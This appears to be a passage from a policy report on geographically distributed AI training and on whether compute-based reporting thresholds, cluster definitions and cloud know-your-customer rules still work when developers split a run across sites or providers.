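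Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, comes closest to a frontier run over a substantial distance. *Building Prometheus* (Meta, 2026) describes a cluster that will have a gigawatt of capacity spread over several buildings within "a single larger region". Meta says its links can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, which is more than the 6 petabits per second that Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt ring needed.

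In October 2026, Meta said it had completed the first phase of Prometheus and used it to train its new Muse Wonder models (Exame, *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão*, 2026). *Meta Prometheus*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, adds that the network connects some buildings more than 100 km apart. Neither article establishes that the Muse Wonder run used those distant buildings. Part of the cluster was still unfinished shortly before the announcement. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* found from infrared video that four of six buildings in one group were operating on 31 August, while another twelve were waiting for power.

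| System | Sites | Distance | Link | Announced capacity | Announced or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater | Wisconsin and Atlanta, with more planned | about 700 miles | dedicated fibre | hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Microsoft |
| Google's TPU clusters | several | not public | Jupiter | over 1 million TPUs | Google Cloud |
| Prometheus | several buildings in and around New Albany, Ohio | over 100 km for some | 16 to 48 petabits per second per pair of regions | 1 gigawatt, about 1 million GPUs | Meta; Hardwareluxx |

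The best evidence that training across distant regions is still a frontier problem comes from Meta's engineers. In May 2026, Li and colleagues described training across regions more than 200 km apart as the next step after cross-building training. They had built a test system that used spools of fibre up to 500 km long to reproduce the delays of distant links between nearby clusters. This suggests that Meta had not yet trained across such distances at full scale. It is weaker evidence about Google and OpenAI, which may have trained over longer distances without disclosing it. An undisclosed frontier run of this kind is plausible, since NVIDIA's test lost less than 4% of its speed over 1,000 km.

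### How far pooled runs are behind

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pooled pre-training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs, a figure that fits only the top of their range. The pooled runs used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, roughly 800 to 8,000 times less than Grok 4, which used about 5×10^26.

The compute used in pooled runs, however, has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, a 1,000-fold gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, or the middle of 2031. Models trained with equal compute still wouldn't be equally good, because low-communication methods need more compute to reach the same quality.

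The evidence gives little reason to revise the 1,000-fold comparison in 2026. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in July. If Covenant-72B trained on a trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 did, then Grok 4 used about 1,200 times as much compute. Staying on the growth trend would require a completed pooled run of about 1.2×10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle than communication. The largest active pool Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar network, achieved about 9×10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, a run on the trend line would take about 150 days, and this report's example of a Grok 4-sized run would take more than 17 years. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centres at about 300 times Templar's rate. Its later estimate of the hardware at Fairwater Atlanta implies a rate about 500 times Templar's, assuming the same 30% efficiency and no growth in Templar.

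Epoch AI uses two older networks to judge how large a pool could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s. In 100 days, a network of that size could complete a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used for GPT-4. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train models, but their owners have spent about $30 billion on equipment and buildings. The same money could buy roughly a gigawatt of AI hardware, enough for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

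From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that pooled networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. The lower end looks optimistic for Templar, since folding@home at its peak was less than three times as fast. The Bitcoin comparison allows for far more growth, but miners were paid for every machine they added, and AI pools would need a similarly strong incentive. Epoch AI thinks the pools are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. This seems right, because frontier companies can afford their own data centres and have little reason to join a pool, so the pools must find their hardware elsewhere.

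Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines to generate traces for reinforcement learning. For the larger INTELLECT-3, which combined fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the company chose a centralised cluster, even though its business includes pooling hardware. That choice also suggests caution about distributed training, although Epoch AI expects the experience to help with larger pooled runs later.

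### Why developers split runs, and why they avoid it

The shortage of electricity at single sites helps explain why the two Fairwater campuses are so far apart. Microsoft says the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work. The chief executive of NextEra, a large US utility, has said that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Epoch AI notes that even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

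Spare power is scattered across the grid. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if they reduced their use for 22 hours a year at times of peak demand. A developer that can train at several sites can build wherever this capacity is available, without waiting for one utility to expand its network. It can also add sites later if the first campus runs out of room.

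A second reason to train across sites is to use existing hardware, and it applies to much smaller sites. New chips don't reach every data centre at the same time, and older chips remain useful for years. Douillard explains that Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo partly to use this scattered capacity. Microsoft is connecting the Fairwater sites to its earlier supercomputers. In *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, measuredai reports that Meta has added nearby capacity from cloud providers and shared data centres to Prometheus. A developer can therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to split a run across mid-sized sites, even when no power shortage forces it to.

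Besides the permits and the extra points of failure, a split run takes more engineering work, because the developer must coordinate schedules and save the run's state across all the sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reporting on a 2026 supercomputing conference, explains that fast links alone don't make two clusters behave like one. Packet loss, congestion and fibre delay can leave chips idle, so the communication software has to suit the network. The developer also needs workers and materials in several places.

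Li and colleagues considered only "lossless" methods for Meta's runs because other methods might interfere with the work of the researchers who tune and debug the models. This rules out low-communication training. Google has worked on developing low-communication methods that Meta's production team seems unwilling to accept. A single cluster also gives a developer more choice of training methods, because it can run distributed methods as well as communication-heavy ones that may not work across several campuses.

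According to the trade site Converge Digest, Meta made room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s by emptying five neighbouring data centres that were already in use, digging new fibre trenches and designing robots to move the racks. Spreading the run over distant data centres would have avoided much of this disruption, so Meta evidently thought it was worth keeping the chips close together.

In October 2025, Epoch AI forecast that developers would build gigawatt campuses first and link them later, which has proved only partly correct. Microsoft and Meta are building very large sites, and the data-centre company Crusoe has designed a campus in Wyoming that could eventually reach 10 gigawatts. But developers are linking sites well before they reach 10 gigawatts, the scale at which Epoch AI expected them to prefer splitting training across sites. Microsoft connected its Atlanta site to Wisconsin as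 soon as the Atlanta site opened, and Meta designed Prometheus as a regional network even though its planned capacity is only one gigawatt.

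## Reporting thresholds for training runs and for clusters

A training threshold counts the operations in a run wherever they happen, so spreading Prometheus over a region does not change whether Meta must report a run. The layout could determine whether Meta has anything to report under a cluster threshold, which counts the hardware in one place or on one network.

### Laws that count operations

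The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the current thresholds for frontier models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" when the cumulative amount of computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

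The 10^25 threshold survived the Act's first major revision and still appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as amended up to 27 July 2026. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had recommended raising it to 10^26 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, arguing that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

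A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate a model without having been notified of it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the duty even before training. Because developers allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total and, if it is above 10^25, notify the Commission before the main training run starts. Otherwise, they should keep tracking their use. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

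California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish information about a model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 does not require developers to notify the authorities in advance that a run will cross the threshold.

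New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also set a minimum computing cost of $100 million and covered some models distilled from larger ones. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill that December brought it close to California's law.

### Counting a run that is in pieces

None of these three laws defines a covered model by where its training took place. The European Commission lets providers calculate total training compute from the number of chips, their peak rate, the share of that peak they achieve and the running time. This method works for any number of sites. If a run uses several types of chip, the provider takes a weighted average of their peak rates. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

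In the Grok 4-sized example, each of ten equal sites performs 5×10^25 FLOP, but the developer must count the total, 5×10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's. Changing the numerical precision doesn't help the developer either, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whether 8-bit or 16-bit.

Splitting a run across sites can even push it over a training threshold, because low-communication training needs more compute to produce an equally good model. By Epoch AI's rule for this extra compute, a run that would take 7×10^24 FLOP at one site would take nearly 1.6 times as much across ten, or about 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

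The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company or its chips are, so training compute used at sites in five countries counts toward one total. A model that never reaches the EU market is outside the Act, however large the training run. The Commission treats purely internal use as placing a model on the market only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A foreign government training a model in secret would not have to notify the Commission. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained a frontier model or begun to, whether or not it releases the model, but the state can enforce the law only against developers within its jurisdiction.

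**Several legal entities.** A company that commissions a model from another company and sells it under its own name is the provider. Any later work on the model "on behalf of the provider" also counts towards the same model. Using a separate subsidiary or contractor for each site therefore makes no difference under the guidelines.

For a consortium, the Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. This works well for multi-campus training, which by definition has one coordinating developer, but badly for an internet pool with no coordinator, where the Commission would have to decide which participants to hold responsible. California's revenue test has a similar weakness because it adds up the revenue of affiliates, and independent contributors to a pool are not affiliates.

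The reporting rules have a gap when independent companies train the same model one after another. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated one adds 2.9×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.19×10^25 FLOP in total, but on this reading neither company has to notify anyone, because the first used less than 10^25 FLOP and the second used less than a third of the original compute.

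Erben and colleagues had proposed a stricter rule, which would require notification once the original training and the later enhancement together exceed the threshold. The Commission could still act on a model that falls into the gap, if it noticed the model, because its one-third criterion is only indicative and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

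**Reinforcement learning at other sites.** The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes computing used to generate synthetic data that the developer keeps private, even if the developer later discards some of it. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the computing used to generate reinforcement learning traces counts at any site.

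Whether a training run crosses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP can depend on whether the compute used to generate traces is counted. Suppose a developer uses 6×10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1×10^24 for the training steps of reinforcement learning, all at one site. If other sites use four times as much compute on traces as those training steps need, the ratio in INTELLECT-2, they add 4×10^24 FLOP. The total is then 1.1×10^25, but an inspector with perfect records from the main site would see only 7×10^24 and conclude that the model was below the threshold. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that covers generating the traces.

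**Models merged after separate training.** When a developer merges or averages the weights (the trained parameters) of several models, the Commission adds up the compute that went into all of them. Ten models of 9×10^24 FLOP each, averaged into one, count as 9×10^25 FLOP. DiLoCo repeats this operation, averaging separately trained copies every few hundred steps, so a developer can't present eight replicas as eight small models. Dividing BLOOM's training into 58 separate jobs, as in RAND's calculation, wouldn't reduce the total either if the jobs went into one final model. The guidelines are less clear about ten separate models that answer questions as a group without sharing weights.

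Dividing a project by function offers more ways to avoid the EU threshold than dividing it by location, and a company can do it within a single building. The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because providers may be unable to distinguish such data from other public text. It also does not count the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. A company could train a large parent with 5×10^26 FLOP and then a capable student with 9×10^24, and the student would be below the threshold. The parent would still be above it, but if the company used the parent only internally, the Commission would have to establish that it was on the market.

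### Rules that count hardware

The United States had a cluster threshold for about 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, on large computing clusters. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
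- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Transitively means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B to C, then all three belong to the cluster.
- Its theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

The order required any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Ansari describes this as a duty on cloud providers, which is too narrow. Erben and colleagues describe it more accurately as a duty on companies in general.

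In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have changed the definition. The rule dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, raised the network speed to 300 Gbit/s, and specified that owners should calculate capacity "without sparsity". Manufacturers often quote a peak rate twice as high by assuming that the chip uses sparsity, a feature that lets it skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on clusters and training runs they planned for the following six months.

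President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. No federal duty to report AI clusters appears to have replaced it. The AI Act has no cluster threshold either, and in 2025 Erben and colleagues still described a map of large clusters as something EU regulators could create. The nearest European equivalent is the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy performance every year. It would cover an 8 MW site, but the reports don't reveal how many AI chips a site holds.

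| Instrument | Threshold | Does location matter? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | no | in force |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | no | in force |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | no | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110, models | more than 10^26 operations | no | revoked |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second, over 100 Gbit/s | yes, one data centre | revoked |
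| Commerce proposal, clusters | more than 10^20 operations per second, over 300 Gbit/s | only through the network | never final |

In Ansari's view, the executive order set an important precedent by showing that governments can administer compute reporting, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies wanted to mislead. The precedent is weak for clusters because the permanent rule never took effect.

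### The example under a cluster threshold

The threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit rate, or 42 MW of IT power on the hardware at Fairwater Atlanta. The Atlanta campus has about 15 times that capacity. The hardware for the Grok 4-sized example, with a combined peak of 1.9×10^20 FLOP/s, would have exceeded the threshold in one data centre. Divided equally between two, it would have come to about 9.6×10^19 FLOP/s at each, just below the threshold. The developer could therefore have avoided reporting under the executive order with two sites rather than ten.

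That result depends on how the owner calculates peak capacity. The order set no numerical precision and didn't mention sparsity, so the same 97,500 chips could have had three different capacities:

| How the owner counts | Peak of 97,500 H100s | Equal sites needed to stay below 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 9.6×10^19 FLOP/s | 1 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.9×10^20 FLOP/s | 2 |
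| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.9×10^20 FLOP/s | 4 |

The Commerce Department's wording would have settled how to treat sparsity, but a workable cluster threshold also has to name the precision. An owner that counted in 16 bits could have kept all the hardware in one building without reporting it. A training threshold can avoid naming a precision by counting operations as the chips perform them.

The threshold was high enough that a site just below it could still carry out a large training run. At 30% of its peak, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 39 days and 10^25 in four. Even larger runs could have gone unreported if they were split across sites. A run five times the size of the example, 2.5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, would fit on ten sites of 40 MW, each just below the threshold when performance is counted at 8-bit precision.

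The two American definitions differ most on linked sites. Under the executive order, two data centres counted as two clusters, however much fibre connected them. The order left open whether several buildings on one campus were a "single datacenter", so it isn't clear how it would have applied to the five neighbouring buildings where Meta trained Llama 4.

The Commerce Department's definition could have treated a ring of distant sites as one cluster if the links between them counted as "data center networking". The ten-site example needs far more than 300 Gbit/s between neighbours if it synchronises after every batch, but only about 80 with Decoupled DiLoCo, or 4 with a full exchange spread over 500 batches. If the developer used a low-communication method and rented only that much capacity, each site would have remained a separate cluster under the proposed rule. The proposal would therefore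 have covered runs split across sites that need thousands of kilometres of dedicated fibre, but not low-communication runs, which are already hard to detect.

Lowering the speed threshold to 1 Gbit/s would cover these sites, but a cloud company's entire international network might then qualify as one cluster, because large data centres have ordinary connections faster than that. A simpler rule would drop the network condition and count all the computing capacity that one company owns. The ten-site developer would then have to report, whichever training method it used. But a company could still avoid reporting by renting chips from others, and every large cloud provider would always be above the threshold, so a report would be weak evidence that anyone was training a large model.

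### Does decentralised training undo compute thresholds?

The best-known argument that distributed training undermines compute thresholds comes from the American policy analyst Dean Ball. He made it in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional soon after California's AI bill SB 1047 was vetoed in September 2024. The essay uses "decentralized" for any training across several data centres. Ball suggests there may be many ways to divide up 10^26 operations. His main example is a rule requiring data centres to identify customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. He argues that such a rule would show people exactly how to avoid it, by splitting the run into chunks, perhaps only three or four, and keeping each one below the limit at any one facility.

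Ball is right about rules of that kind. The Grok 4-sized run in the example could be split into even fewer pieces and still fall below a cluster threshold. He also wrote that nobody knew how many facilities could share a run, how far apart they could be, or whether they could use different chips or belong to different companies. Tests by NVIDIA and Google have since shown that a run can span distant sites and use different kinds of chips, and pooled runs have used hardware from many owners, but all of these runs were far below frontier scale.

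The argument doesn't apply to a reporting duty on the developer. If a developer splits a run of 10^26 operations across four sites, it must still count the total under the AI Act or SB 53. It knows the total because it cannot coordinate the run without knowing which sites take part and how much work each one does. The number of sites doesn't matter if the authorities know who the developer is and it reports truthfully.

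Ball partly concedes this. He calls compute thresholds "perfectly reasonable" for the models that the four largest companies would train over the next few years, and he isn't very worried that a leading company would hide the scale of its runs. His concern is "some other actor". A company that sells its models would find it difficult to stay unknown, since it has to offer them to somebody. Ball's point still holds, in a weaker form, for a developer that keeps its model to itself or lies about its size. Splitting the run leaves each outside witness with less evidence that the developer has a duty to report, although the duty remains.

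The Hyperdimensional essay also raises objections unrelated to distance. It argues that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies, and that developers learn to do more with less computing, so a higher threshold misses capable models. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, can also gain ability from computing done after training. Erben and colleagues, answering similar criticism from another researcher, point out that the AI Act does not rely on the threshold alone, because the Commission can designate a smaller model for its capabilities. They would use the threshold only to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. These objections are good reasons to revise the threshold regularly.

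### Checking a developer's total

A training threshold still legally applies when a developer splits a run across sites, but someone other than the developer must be able to check the total compute. The European Commission asks a provider to report its compute to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate, but doesn't list the sites among the details the notification should cover. The estimate may be off by up to 30% in either direction, so a provider can report 9.8×10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure is 1.2×10^25.

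Erben and colleagues propose checking reported compute by comparing two estimates from the developer, one calculated from the hardware and one from the size of the model and its training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the researchers treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report. A developer with a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would have to understate it fiftyfold to get below the EU threshold, and the comparison might well expose that. It would not expose a developer that adjusted both estimates consistently, because the developer supplies all the inputs.

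Splitting a run across sites makes it easier to understate its compute by leaving out a site. Omitting two of ten equal sites lowers the total by 20%, well within the permitted error. This would not help the developer of the Grok 4-sized run, since even one of its ten sites performs five times the EU threshold. But if a developer split a run of 1.1×10^25 FLOP equally across ten sites and left one out, the reported total would be 9.9×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for notification. Cross-checks are far too coarse to find a missing site in a run this close to the threshold.

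Two of the other checks that Erben and colleagues describe work equally well for any number of sites. Regulators can investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This method is rough, partly because compute predicts average performance much better than performance on a particular task, and partly because a model taught by a larger one would also look suspicious. Employees can also report a false declaration, and the EU's whistleblower directive protects those who report breaches of the AI Act. More people probably know about some part of a run when it is spread over ten sites, though fewer people at any one site may know the total compute.

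Records held by others are the best evidence, but for a distributed run they are split among sites and cloud providers. A provider has to document how much energy the training consumed, and a regulator could convert that figure into hours of chip use. To confirm the figure independently, the regulator would need electricity records from every site and would have to subtract the energy used for other work. Cloud providers know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but Erben and colleagues note that a determined developer could divide its work among several cloud providers. They also estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need other governments' help to get these records.

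A more detailed notification would make the total easier to check. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers describe the clusters used in each phase of training, and possibly the network between them if the run is geographically distributed. In the ten-site example, the Commission could then compare the chip count and running time declared for each site with the records of a landlord, utility or cloud provider. This would show whether the declared sites did what the developer claims. To rule out an eleventh site, someone would have to account for the rest of the developer's chips, including rented ones, or trace the traffic that left the declared sites.

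### Checking a cluster

A cluster threshold requires much less information about what the chips are doing. An inspector who can enter a building can count the chips, look up their peak rate and multiply, without learning anything about the model. A regulator could also use sales records to work out who owns enough hardware for a reportable cluster, and Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip vendors to disclose large sales for this purpose. They consider this kind of mapping feasible partly because few organisations have clusters large enough for a run above the threshold, and because those clusters are geographically concentrated.

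Both advantages weaken when a run is split. The Grok 4-sized example needs fewer than 10,000 H100s at each of ten sites, and many more organisations can own a site of that size than one of 100,000. To cover every such site, a regulator would have to lower the cluster threshold from 10^20 to about 10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly 5,000 H100s and 4 MW of IT power. Treaty designers have proposed even lower registration thresholds. Each reduction adds sites that have nothing to do with frontier training, and a list of sites doesn't show which of them are being used to train the same model. To find that out, the regulator would have to know who is using each site at a given time, and at rented sites the cloud provider holds that information.

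## Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud providers know who is using a rented site because they bill that customer. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require them to find out who is really behind their largest accounts and to report some of those accounts to the government. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. The rules are difficult to apply to AI training when a run is split among providers, because each provider sees only its own share.

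### What a provider would have to do

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a scheme for customers whose rented compute exceeds a set number of FLOP. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. They had two aims: to give the US government early warning of powerful models, and to close a gap that lets foreign customers use export-controlled chips remotely. The provider would have to do the following:

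1. Identify the customer. The provider collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors and a tax number, and checks them against official registries. It also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company. US financial rules count anyone who has substantial control or owns at least 25%.
2. Recognise a large job. The provider converts chip-hours into FLOP and watches the total grow, with internal warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It cuts off a customer who reaches the threshold without having passed the identity check.
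3. Report the customer if it fits a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined. Warning signs include unexplained funding, close ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need.

Egan and Heim expect it to be obvious which customers to check. They argue that most will use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, and that anyone who wants thousands of scarce GPUs usually has to negotiate with a sales team. This expectation is reasonable for a customer who rents everything from one provider. But a developer that divides a run between providers can have several accounts just below the threshold instead of one far above it.

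Chip-hours also give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may leave chips idle or use them for several jobs. Egan and Heim note that a developer can use two to four times as much compute in total as in the final training run. A provider that reports every customer above a chip-hour threshold will therefore report some that never did a training run that large.

### The American proposal of 2024

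In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to make part of this compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American providers of computing infrastructure, and foreign resellers of American cloud services, to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

Providers would also have had to report some training runs. According to *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the duty covered any transaction with a foreign person that the provider knew "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by refusing to look. The deadline was 15 days after the provider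 became aware of the training, according to Security Magazine.

The department had not yet settled which models would count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Secretary of Commerce was to publish the technical parameters later. Until then, the best guide was Executive Order 14110, which the rule was partly meant to carry out. That order set a threshold of 10^26 operations.

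It is unclear how the rule would have applied to a split training run. A provider renting 20,000 H100s to a foreign start-up would have had good reason to suspect that the customer was training a model. But it might not have known that its share belonged to a larger run, and the phrase "could result" leaves room for argument about whether it would have had to ask. The proposal did not cover American customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) recommends including those that use compute at frontier scale, since domestic developers may also produce dangerous models.

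The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The duty to report AI training rested on Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The identity checks rested on an older order, from January 2021, which might still support a narrower rule. The department doesn't appear to have issued one, so American cloud providers probably have no federal duty in late 2026 to identify or report customers because those customers train large models. It is less certain whether providers elsewhere have such a duty.

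Order 14110 left the details of identity verification to a rule that is still unfinished, so Ansari overstates the order's effect in writing that it "imposed identity verification requirements" on providers.

### What each provider sees

Heim and colleagues examined what providers already record. Billing systems record the type and number of chips each customer rents and the hours of use. Monitoring systems track power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some also track how busy each chip is. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster. They don't normally see the customer's code or training data, and many advertise this as a feature.

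| | One provider's records | All the providers' records combined |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | the company that signed the contract | whether several contracts lead to the same owner |
| Compute | chip-hours at its own sites | chip-hours across the whole run |
| Outside traffic | its volume and destination addresses | whether those addresses belong to other rented sites |
| Code and training data | normally hidden | normally hidden |

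According to Heim and colleagues, a developer that spreads a training run over several of one provider's data centres is fairly easy to notice, because the provider has records from all of them.

The records also differ in reliability. Heim and colleagues consider it very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify the number of chips it rents or the hours it uses them, but customers can falsify much of the identity information. This is a problem when a developer splits a training run across several accounts, because a regulator has to know that the accounts belong to the same developer before it can add up their chips and hours.

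### The comparison with cash deposits

Compute structuring takes its name from a practice in banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. When the government began to enforce this, some customers divided their money into smaller deposits, at different banks or on different days.

Banking law addresses this in several ways. Under the Bank Secrecy Act's regulations, a bank must add together cash deposits made on the same day if it knows that they come from the same person. Splitting deposits to stay below the reporting limit, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money is legal. Banks must also report suspicious activity below the limit, and section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering with one another. The reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence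 unit, which can connect deposits at different banks even if the banks don't know about each other's deposits.

The law had little effect until the government enforced it. Egan and Heim report that regulators largely ignored its reporting requirement from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

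Compute is in some ways easier to police than cash. Very few customers rent tens of thousands of chips, whereas anyone can make a $9,000 deposit. The parts of a training run also have to exchange data, or at least pass along a partly trained model, while separate deposits need no connection to each other.

An offence of structuring would fit compute less well than it fits bank deposits. Someone who makes five deposits of $9,000 in a week often has no good explanation, but a developer that rents from five providers may have taken whatever capacity was available. Prosecutors would have to prove that the developer meant to avoid a report. The offence would be more useful if developers also had to declare every site in a run, because leaving one out would be evidence of intent.

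### Five providers for one run

If a developer rented the hardware for the Grok 4-sized example (5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days) in equal parts from five providers, each would supply about 19,500 H100-equivalents for 8-bit training, or 39,000 for 16-bit. The 8-bit share would draw about 16 MW, and no provider would accept an order this large without speaking to the customer. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a request for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network already makes it much more likely that the customer plans large-scale training.

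Each provider's share also comes to 10^26 FLOP, exactly the reporting threshold in Order 14110. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their peak rate. That looks too high, because the same assumptions give about 38,000 chips at the H100's peak 16-bit rate and 19,000 at its peak 8-bit rate. A provider that relied on their estimate could therefore overlook a reportable customer.

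The reporting level determines how many providers the developer needs. The smallest number of equal shares that would all stay below the level is as follows, assuming 8-bit training and no extra compute for low-communication methods:

| Reporting level | Providers needed | H100-equivalents rented from each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 | about 16,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 51 | about 1,900 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 501 | about 195 |

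Low-communication training would raise these numbers because it requires extra compute. Under Epoch AI's rule for estimating that extra compute, the developer would need eight providers at the highest level and about 130 at 10^25, though the second figure relies on a much longer extrapolation.

Egan and Heim's internal warnings would make evasion even harder. If a developer used six providers, each share would reach 83% of a 10^26 threshold and set off both warnings. The developer would need 11 providers to stay below the 50% warning at each one. But other providers don't see a warning inside one company, so it helps only if that company then asks the customer what else it is renting.

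Heim and colleagues make a similar argument on a larger scale. If the government sets the threshold just above current models, they write, the next generation will need about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten capable providers and avoid notice at all of them. The argument is strong for the largest models but weaker for a developer content with a model somewhat behind the frontier. If the threshold stays at 10^26, that developer could train a Grok 4-sized model with six providers.

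It is also easy to underestimate how many providers could take part. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. But a company that can't host a whole run may be able to host a sixth of one, and many more companies could supply 200 chips. Lowering the reporting level raises both the number of providers the developer needs and the number it can choose from. At a reporting level of 10^25, though, coordinating more than 50 contracts would be a serious obstacle.

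A developer could also use the providers one after another, continuing the same run at each. To finish in 100 days with five providers, it would have to rent all 97,500 chips from each for 20 days. An order of that size would stand out on its first day, which is why Heim and colleagues recommend that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total.

### When the developer owns the chips

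If a company trains a model on its own hardware, there is no customer to check. Google and Meta do much of their training this way. Other developers have close partnerships with their cloud providers, as OpenAI does with Microsoft.

Egan and Heim suggest that large companies using their own compute might have to monitor it and keep the same records as a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues agree that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. But the check loses most of its value when a company reports on itself, or on a partner in which it has invested billions, because it has a motive to understate how much compute was used. An outside provider has little to gain from hiding a customer's training run. Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower protection, direct inspections, and possibly licences for providers. They also raise the possibility of using antitrust law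 to limit the closest partnerships.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are more useful against a developer that is unknown to the authorities and has to rent computing power. They would do very little against a government that trains models in its own data centres.

### Pooling the reports

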